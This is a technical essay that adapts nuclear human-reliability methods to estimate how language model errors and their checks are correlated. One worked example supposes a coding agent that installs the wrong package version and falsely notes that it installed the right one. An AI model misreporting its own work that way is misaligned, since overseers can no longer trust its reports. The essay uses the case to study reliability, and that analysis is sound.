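| Samples per step | Wrong on easy steps | Wrong on hard steps | Wrong overall |
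|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% | 7.8% |
| 5, with a majority vote | less than 0.01% | 68% | 6.8% |
| Very many, with a majority vote | 0% | 100% | 10% |

Taking five samples helps a little, but taking a very large number gives a worse result than taking one. In this example, a sample is wrong 7.8% of the time overall, but 47% of the time when another sample of the same step is wrong. The weight is therefore 0.42, close to high dependence. Neither sample can influence the other, but the difficulty of the step is a common cause of both errors.

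High agreement between samples is limited evidence that an answer is right, because it rules out occasional slips much better than misconceptions shared by the samples.

### Reviews by a different model

A second model might not share the first model's misconceptions. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems and judge solutions. They calculated how much accuracy would improve if a solver kept trying until the judge accepted an answer. The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when the judge came from a different model family. Judges also accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own.

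More accurate models gained no more from judging their own answers than less accurate models did, and they were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. One possible reason is that they had already done much of the checking. Qwen3 models checked their work without being asked in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Song's planted errors allow a direct estimate of dependence between two reviewers. In one pair of reviews, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 found 64. They found 35 of the same errors and both missed 65. GPT-5.4 therefore missed 69% of the 94 errors that Claude had missed, compared with 57% of all the errors. Using 57% as the basic miss rate gives

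a = (0.69 - 0.57) / (1 - 0.57) = 0.28,

which is between moderate and high dependence. A second fresh review by Claude found only 8 of the 94 remaining errors, while GPT-5.4 found 29. The same calculation gives a weight of about 0.6 for the two Claude reviews.

The contrast is less certain than it looks. Claude's other two runs found only 37 and 29 errors. Taking the difference between the two conditional miss rates, as in THERP's model, gives 0.32 for the mixed pair and between 0.29 and 0.43 for the two Claude reviews. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, so adding a better reviewer may account for much of the benefit, whether or not it is a different model.

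These weights also reflect how hard the errors were to find. Claude's fresh reviews caught 48% of planted factual errors but only 13% of errors about how the work would function in practice. Two reviewers would miss many of the same hard errors even if they shared no particular weakness. Song's automatic scoring adds some uncertainty because it matched reviews to Korean descriptions of the errors, while many of Claude's reviews were in English.

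In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions they did so 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often, even if they came from different companies.

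These rates show that comparing two models' answers would leave many errors undetected. On the first set, the comparison would reveal a disagreement in only 40% of the cases where both models were wrong. The rates aren't dependence weights, because they include only questions that both models got wrong and so don't show how often the second model fails when the first does.

Two models may choose the same wrong answer because it is more attractive than the other wrong options, rather than because the models are similar. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by comparing each pair's agreement with how often other models choose the same wrong answer to that question. The answer key can also be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a science question for which the key lists B but every model chose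 D.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. But a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so part of this correlation would exist even between models that had nothing in common.

Voting across models has the same limitation as voting across samples. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of them. The best single model was right on 90.5%. If each model were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the vote would be right on more than 99% of questions.

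Overlap can be much smaller on a stricter measure. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result, because their measure leaves out every question that the second model got right. The low overlap suggests that a second model can be useful for the errors that repeated sampling misses.

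### When outside feedback lowers dependence

Swain and Guttmann's lowest miss rate, 0.01, was for a checker who takes a measurement. The instrument's reading doesn't depend on what the checker expects to see. A calculator gives a language model the same advantage. If the model has multiplied two numbers wrongly, the calculator's result won't repeat the error.

The tool helps only with errors it can detect. If the model misreads the question and sets up the wrong calculation, a calculator will give the correct answer to the wrong problem. Suppose 60% of a model's errors are arithmetic slips and the other 40% are misreadings. A calculator that catches every slip but no misreadings lowers an error rate of 5% only to 2%, and a second calculator would not lower it further.

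Similar reasoning applies to a test suite, which runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Tests that someone else wrote from the original requirements can expose a misunderstanding in the program. If the model wrote the tests itself, they may contain the same misunderstanding and so fail to expose it, though they can still catch slips in the code. The analyst should therefore estimate dependence separately for slips and misunderstandings, much as Swain and Guttmann chose different levels for forgetting a pair of valves and for turning them the wrong way.

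Some tasks can be checked independently without any tool. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, because the checker only has to look for repeated digits. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found larger gains from verification on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on factual questions. Checking a fact from memory requires the same knowledge as answering the question, so a model that lacks it is likely to fail at both.

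Jin and colleagues tried to make a single model's check on its own answer more independent. The model first identifies a visual detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative. In a fresh context, it describes that detail without seeing either answer, and then it decides which answer the description supports. The model accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than with the best method that only hid the original answer.

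An earlier version of the check caught 24% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also overturned 12% of the correct ones. Whether such a check helps overall depends on how common errors are. If a model has accepted 95 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, a check with these rates would catch about one error and reject about 11 correct answers.

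## Longer memory, changed context and self-correction

In THERP's chain, the chance of an error at each step depends only on the step before it, but a language model works from everything in its context, so an error 50 steps back may also matter.

### Does the step before last still matter?

An analyst can test the one-step assumption by taking all the steps that follow a success and grouping them by the outcome of the step before that success. If THERP's chain is right, the two groups fail equally often, because the earlier outcome adds no information once the most recent one is known. Most errors are followed by a success, so the test needs only slightly more data than estimating P(F|F).

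One alternative is a model driven by the share of past errors. The chance of failure is then

q + b × (share of earlier steps that were wrong),

where q is the error rate with a clean history and b is the strength of the effect. This is a simple version of self-conditioning as Sinha and colleagues described it. The table compares it with the pure snowballing model, using p = q = 0.01 and a = b = 0.5.

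| Errors in steps 1 to 10 | Chance that step 11 fails, snowballing | Chance that step 11 fails, share of past errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Only step 10 | 50.5% | 6% |
| Only step 9 | 1% | 6% |
| Only step 3 | 1% | 6% |

Over 100 steps, both models have a 37% chance of an error-free run and almost the same average number of errors, 1.96 and 1.89. The memory test would distinguish them, but the success rate and the pooled error rate would not.

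The two models also differ in how long runs of consecutive errors last. Under snowballing, a run continues with probability 50.5% however long it has lasted, so run lengths follow a geometric distribution. In the other model, an error after ten correct steps raises the next step's chance of failure to only 5.5%, a second error in a row raises it to 9.3%, and a third to 12.5%. Long runs are therefore rare unless they begin early, when one error is a large share of the history.

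Under snowballing, a single correct step returns the error rate to normal. If the error rate instead depends on the share of past steps that failed, a model whose only error so far was at step 1 still has a 6% chance of failing step 11 and a 1.5% chance of failing step 101.

The evidence so far favors a longer memory. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv found that accuracy depended more on the whole answer so far than on its latest part, and in the experiments on contextual drag, a second wrong attempt in the context often did further harm. Small failures also seem to accumulate in nuclear plant accidents. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) cites a review of 35 incidents, most of which involved 6 to 12 small failures that mattered only in combination. However, investigators of an accident will usually find some small failures, and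 the review doesn't report how many occur on uneventful days.

The memory test can give a positive result even when earlier errors don't influence later ones. In the earlier example of independent errors, where half the tasks had a 2% error rate and half had 18%, a step that follows a success fails 16% of the time if the step before that success failed, and 9% of the time if that step also succeeded. The rates differ because a task with an older failure is probably a hard one. Comparing repeated attempts at the same task removes this effect.

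Sometimes the dependence between actions varies with the time between them rather than the number of steps. *Dynamic Approach to Dependency Analysis in Human Reliability Analysis* (Ahn, Heo and colleagues, 2022) models stress during a steam generator leak in a nuclear plant. In the model, the stress from an action peaks an hour after the action begins and disappears three hours after it ends. Four early actions therefore affect one another, but a fifth, about ten hours into the event, is unaffected by their stress. Fatigue builds up separately until the shift changes.

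In this model, even a successful action can make later failures more likely, because it can still be stressful. A language model might have a similar problem if a correct but very long tool result filled its context. Counting only earlier failures would miss that effect.

### Errors from a lasting bad state

An error may also be a sign that something has already gone wrong, without causing the errors that follow. In their calibration example, Swain and Guttmann assumed that a technician who accepts a second suspicious adjustment will certainly accept a third, because the second acceptance shows that the technician is unsuspicious by nature.

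A hidden-regime model describes such cases with states that the analyst can't observe directly. For example, an agent might fail 0.5% of its steps in a good state and 30% in a bad one, with a 0.2% chance per step of entering the bad state and a 10% chance per step of leaving it. The errors themselves don't affect the agent's state or cause later errors.

This agent fails 1.1% of its steps overall, but 15% of the steps right after an error. An analyst who looked only at neighboring steps would report moderate dependence. The table compares the agent with a THERP chain that has the same error rate and the same correlation between neighboring steps.

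| | Hidden states | THERP's chain |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between neighboring steps | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Correlation between steps two apart | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Correlation between steps ten apart | 0.05 | Almost 0 |
| Chance that 100 steps all succeed | 51% | 39% |

The hidden states concentrate the errors in fewer trajectories, so more trajectories have no errors. THERP's weight fits the neighboring steps perfectly here but predicts the whole procedure poorly.

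Chakrabarti fitted a model with three hidden states to text from language models. It works on tokens rather than claims, using the disagreement δ between a model and a larger one. Each state has its own typical pattern of disagreement and its own chances of changing to the other states. The fitting procedure looks for the values that make the observed sequence most likely, and then estimates which state the model was in at each token. The three states are:

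- **Grounded:** the two models largely agree.
- **Precarious:** the smaller model is confident and the average disagreement is small, but the disagreement varies widely among the tokens it might choose.
- **Diverged:** the smaller model is uncertain, and both the average disagreement and its spread are large.

Chakrabarti then looked at the text between an unsupported claim and the next claim when the two were at most ten tokens apart. For the 14B model, the precarious state was 69% more common when the next claim was also unsupported than when it was supported. The difference was 15% for the 8B model and close to zero for the smallest models.

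This is evidence against THERP's chain, at least for the larger models. If the outcome of the first claim contained all the relevant information, the state of the text after it would not help predict the outcome of the second. But the words just before a claim may already commit the model to it, for example by introducing a name or a date. The precarious state could then be the beginning of the second error rather than a lasting condition that leads to it.

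The state may also not last long enough to connect many claims. After the first unsupported claim, the model's own uncertainty halved within one token, while the average disagreement and its spread took three to five tokens to halve. At a half-life of five tokens, only a sixteenth of the increase would remain after 20 tokens, about the length of a sentence. A three-state fit also returns three states whether or not the language model moves between three distinct conditions.

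A longer-lasting bad state would need another source. Apart from files and other outside records, a language model carries nothing from one step to the next except its text and what it has computed from that text. The source might therefore be an obscure subject or a mistaken plan written at the start. A replacement experiment would not detect either one, just as it does not detect other common causes. If the plan is the source, correcting it would help more than deleting the errors.

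### How one failure changes the conditions for the next task

The NRC's newer approach starts from the conditions in which people act. *General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (2021) divides human work into detecting information, understanding it, deciding, acting and coordinating with other teams. Factors such as training, time pressure and unclear procedures make failure in each of these more or less likely.

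Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, apply this framework to dependence. The analyst works out how the first failure changes the situation, identifies the factors that the change makes worse, and recalculates the probability of the second failure. For instance, a misunderstanding of the situation may persist, or the first failure may use up time or equipment that the second task needs.

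The analyst first checks whether the two tasks share a function or system, a crew, a location or a procedure, and whether they are close in time. If none of these applies, the tasks are independent. Dependence is complete only if a fault in a shared procedure probably caused the first failure and nobody has a chance to correct it before the second task. For cases in between, the analyst can use a quick screening calculation or a detailed one.

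For screening, each way in which the first failure makes the second more likely has a value d. If p is the basic error probability of the second task, its probability after the first failure is

1 - (1 - p)(1 - d₁)(1 - d₂)...

This is THERP's formula in another form, because a + (1 - a)p equals 1 - (1 - p)(1 - a). The weight a is now 1 - (1 - d₁)(1 - d₂)..., so the analyst calculates it from specific causes instead of choosing one of five levels. An earlier success never lowers the failure probability below p, which makes this a pure snowballing model. The method also assumes that a relevant success between two failures removes the dependence between them. A success is relevant if it could correct the misunderstanding behind the first failure, so a repair elsewhere in the plant may not count.

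### A reactor startup

Kichline and colleagues' main example comes from a real reactor startup in August 2020. An operator withdrew the control rods, which limit the reactor's power, for 45 seconds without a pause. Power rose too fast and the reactor shut down automatically. The analysts asked what would have happened if the automatic shutdown had failed. The crew would have had three chances to act:

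1. Shut the reactor down by hand when the protection signal appeared.
2. Insert the control rods when power reached its target level, about 10 to 15 seconds later.
3. Add boron, which absorbs neutrons, to the cooling water within about an hour.

On its own, the second action had an estimated failure probability of 0.12. These values describe how failure on the first action would affect it:

| What the two actions share | Value d |
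|---|---|
| Function (controlling the nuclear reaction) | 0.050 |
| Timing | 0.052 |
| Crew | 0.050 |
| Location | 0.002 |
| Procedure | 0 |

Together they give a weight of 0.146, almost exactly THERP's moderate level, and raise the failure probability to 0.25. The detailed analysis then replaced these standard values with a calculation specific to this event, which gave a failure probability of 0.15. That corresponds to a weight of about 0.04, slightly below THERP's low level.

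The third action had a failure probability of 0.0085 on its own and 0.0099 after the first two actions failed, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.001. THERP's low dependence level would have given 0.058, nearly six times as high. By that stage, the crew would have had an hour for a 10-minute task, and the opening of a pressure-relief valve would have given them a strong new cue.

These weights are small partly because the analysts had already included the shared causes in each action's basic error probability. The crew was inexperienced with this kind of startup and communicated poorly, which made all three actions more likely to fail.

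IDHEAS explains its weights better than THERP does, but the standard values still come from judgment. In *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), Kichline, Xing and Chang give the full list and describe how team members individually sorted the effects into low, medium and high, then agreed on numbers in discussion. For example, if a shared function leads the crew to misunderstand the situation, the value is 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3. An analyst who lacks the information to choose should use the highest.

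### The same method for a language model

With a language model, an analyst can measure each effect. For example, suppose a coding agent has to install a software package and then find out why a test is failing. It normally fails the second task 4% of the time. In one run, it installs the wrong version of the package but writes in its notes that it installed the right one. The installation attempts also produce a long error log and use up most of the agent's turns.

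The analyst runs the second task many times with each of these changes alone, and converts the failure rates to weights with Yang and Park's formula:

| Change after the failed installation | Failure rate on the second task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| False note about the version | 12% | 0.083 |
| Fewer turns left | 9% | 0.052 |
| Long error log in the context | 6% | 0.021 |

Combining them gives a failure rate of 18% and a total weight of 0.15, close to moderate dependence. Correcting the note would lower the predicted failure rate to 11%, while removing the log would lower it only to 17%. A single THERP level couldn't show which repair is more useful.

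The analyst should also run the task with all three changes present. The formula assumes that they act separately, but an agent with a false note and few turns left may run out of turns before discovering that the note is wrong. If the measured rate were 30% instead of 18%, the changes would be reinforcing one another. The analyst should test the wrong package itself separately, because it changes the task as well as the agent's context.

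### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) uses one to separate two reasons for dependence. The tasks may share a cause, such as a confusing procedure, in which case the first failure is evidence that the cause is present. Or the first failure may itself change conditions, such as the crew's stress or the time available.

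In an invented example of a shared cause, one prompt in ten is ambiguous, and a model fails each step 20% of the time if the prompt is ambiguous and 1% if it is clear. Its overall error rate is 2.9%. After one failure, the chance that the prompt is ambiguous rises from 10% to 69%, so the chance of failing the next step rises to 14%. After one success, the chance of failing the next step falls slightly, to 2.6%, whereas IDHEAS does not lower the error probability after a success.

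### When an error leads to extra care

Swain and Guttmann gave an example of negative dependence in which a mistake sets off a sound and the operator then works more carefully. THERP's weights can't represent this because they run from 0 to 1, so P(F|F) is never lower than p.

Negative weights can represent greater care after a mistake, but their size depends on the original error rate. If an agent's error rate falls from 10% to 5% after a mistake, the weight is -0.056. If it falls from 1% to 0.5%, the weight is only -0.005, although the rate has halved in both cases. The weight can't go below -p/(1 - p), so a negative weight is always close to zero when errors are rare. Easterling's odds factor L works better here because any value below 1 represents greater care, and 0.5 always means that the odds of failure have halved.

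Yang and Park's practice of setting negative estimates to zero would hide such effects. In small samples, it would also make independent steps look dependent, because some estimates would be positive by chance and others negative, and setting the negative ones to zero leaves an average above zero.

A single weight can also combine opposite effects. Suppose a model fails 4% of steps after a success, 10% after an error it hasn't noticed and 2% after an error it has noticed. If it notices three-quarters of its errors, it fails 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%, of the steps after an error. The weight is then zero, which suggests independence, but a change that made the model notice fewer errors would raise its failure rate after an error above 4%.

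Existing measurements of self-correction don't show whether models make fewer errors after noticing a mistake. Von Recum and colleagues scored final answers, not later steps. Pakhomov and colleagues found that a truthful note about an earlier mistake helped agents with later entries, but didn't compare these agents with ones that had made no mistake. A direct test would compare error rates after noticed errors, unnoticed errors and successes at the same position in the same task.

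Repairing an error is different from making fewer errors afterward. THERP accounts for repair separately, as the probability that someone finds and corrects a mistake before it does harm. In one of Swain and Guttmann's examples, a technician has a 1% chance of leaving an emergency generator switched off after its weekly test, and an inspector misses the mistake 10% of the time, so the probability that the generator stays off all week is 0.001. A second check after four days, with a 5% chance of missing the mistake, reduces the average share of time that the generator is unavailable only to about 0.0006, because the generator has already been off for four days when the check takes place.

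Repair can matter much more than dependence in a long procedure. If a model makes independent errors on 1% of steps but repairs 80% of them before any later step uses the wrong result, its chance of finishing 100 steps with no uncorrected errors rises from 37% to 82%. As with the generator, timing matters, because a correction at step 90 may come after dozens of steps have used the wrong value.

### What the five levels still offer

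For a quick estimate, a single number is often more practical than a hidden-regime model or a network of causes. The weight in the snowballing model is also easy to interpret. Among steps that follow a failed step and would otherwise have succeeded, it is the share that fail because of that earlier failure. With a weight of 0.2, one in five of these steps fails.

Zero and complete dependence are useful bounds. Kichline and colleagues advise setting the probability of the second failure to 1 before doing anything more complicated. If the conclusion stays the same, analysts may not need to analyze dependence.

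Suppose an agent enters 1% of payments wrongly, and a check would miss 10% of those errors if it were independent. The share of all payments that are wrong and get through is 0.1% under zero dependence and 1% under complete dependence. A business that can tolerate 2% doesn't need to know the weight. If the limit is 0.3%, the check is good enough under moderate dependence, which lets through 0.23%, but not under high dependence, which lets through 0.55%. The break-even weight is 0.22, so the analyst only has to find out whether the true weight is above or below that.

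These bounds are less useful for a long series procedure. With a 1% error rate per step, the chance that 100 steps all succeed could be anywhere from 37% to 99%. The bounds also hold only if dependence isn't negative. With negative dependence, the chance could fall as low as zero, which would happen if every run contained exactly one error.

### Minimum joint error probabilities

Even a careful dependence analysis can give an implausibly small joint probability. Swain and Guttmann told analysts to reconsider the dependence level when this happens. Later NRC guidance, which Presley and colleagues quote, suggests that the combined probability of all the human errors in one accident sequence should not fall below about 1 in 100,000 without justification. Some later documents relax this limit to 1 in a million. The limit allows for events outside the model, such as a heart attack in the control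 room, that could defeat several actions at once.

The minimum keeps important accident sequences from being dropped from an analysis when an analyst wrongly assumes independence. It also allows for unidentified causes. But Presley and colleagues report that many analysts treat it as an absolute limit, although it may have been intended only as a prompt to look for overlooked dependence.

A fixed minimum probability can count the same risk twice. If two accident sequences each receive the minimum of 1 in 100,000, their total is 2 in 100,000. But if the same heart attack would cause both, the correct total is still 1 in 100,000. The minimum can also give the same probability to a sequence with two or three chances of recovery and one with four or five. This hides the value of the extra chances and gives the plant no guidance on how to improve.

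The basic idea transfers to language models, because checks can share causes of failure that the analyst hasn't considered. If a model makes an error in 1% of tasks and each of three independent checks misses 1% of errors, an error gets through in one task in 100 million. But if the instructions in one task in 10,000 are so misleading that the model and all three checks misread them in the same way, the rate is at least 1 in 10,000, and a fourth check of the same kind would not bring it below that.

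The figure of 1 in 100,000 doesn't transfer to language models, since it reflects judgments about control room crews. The number of recorded runs is a better basis for limiting how low a failure rate an analyst can claim. If the model and its checks have never failed together in n independent runs, the true joint failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 30,000 runs without a joint failure, an analyst can claim a rate below about 1 in 10,000, but needs about 300,000 to claim one below 1 in 100,000. Those runs must resemble the tasks the model will face in use. When the analyst can identify a shared cause, such as a misleading instruction or an outage at the model's provider, including that cause in the calculation once is better than adding the same minimum to every procedure it affects.
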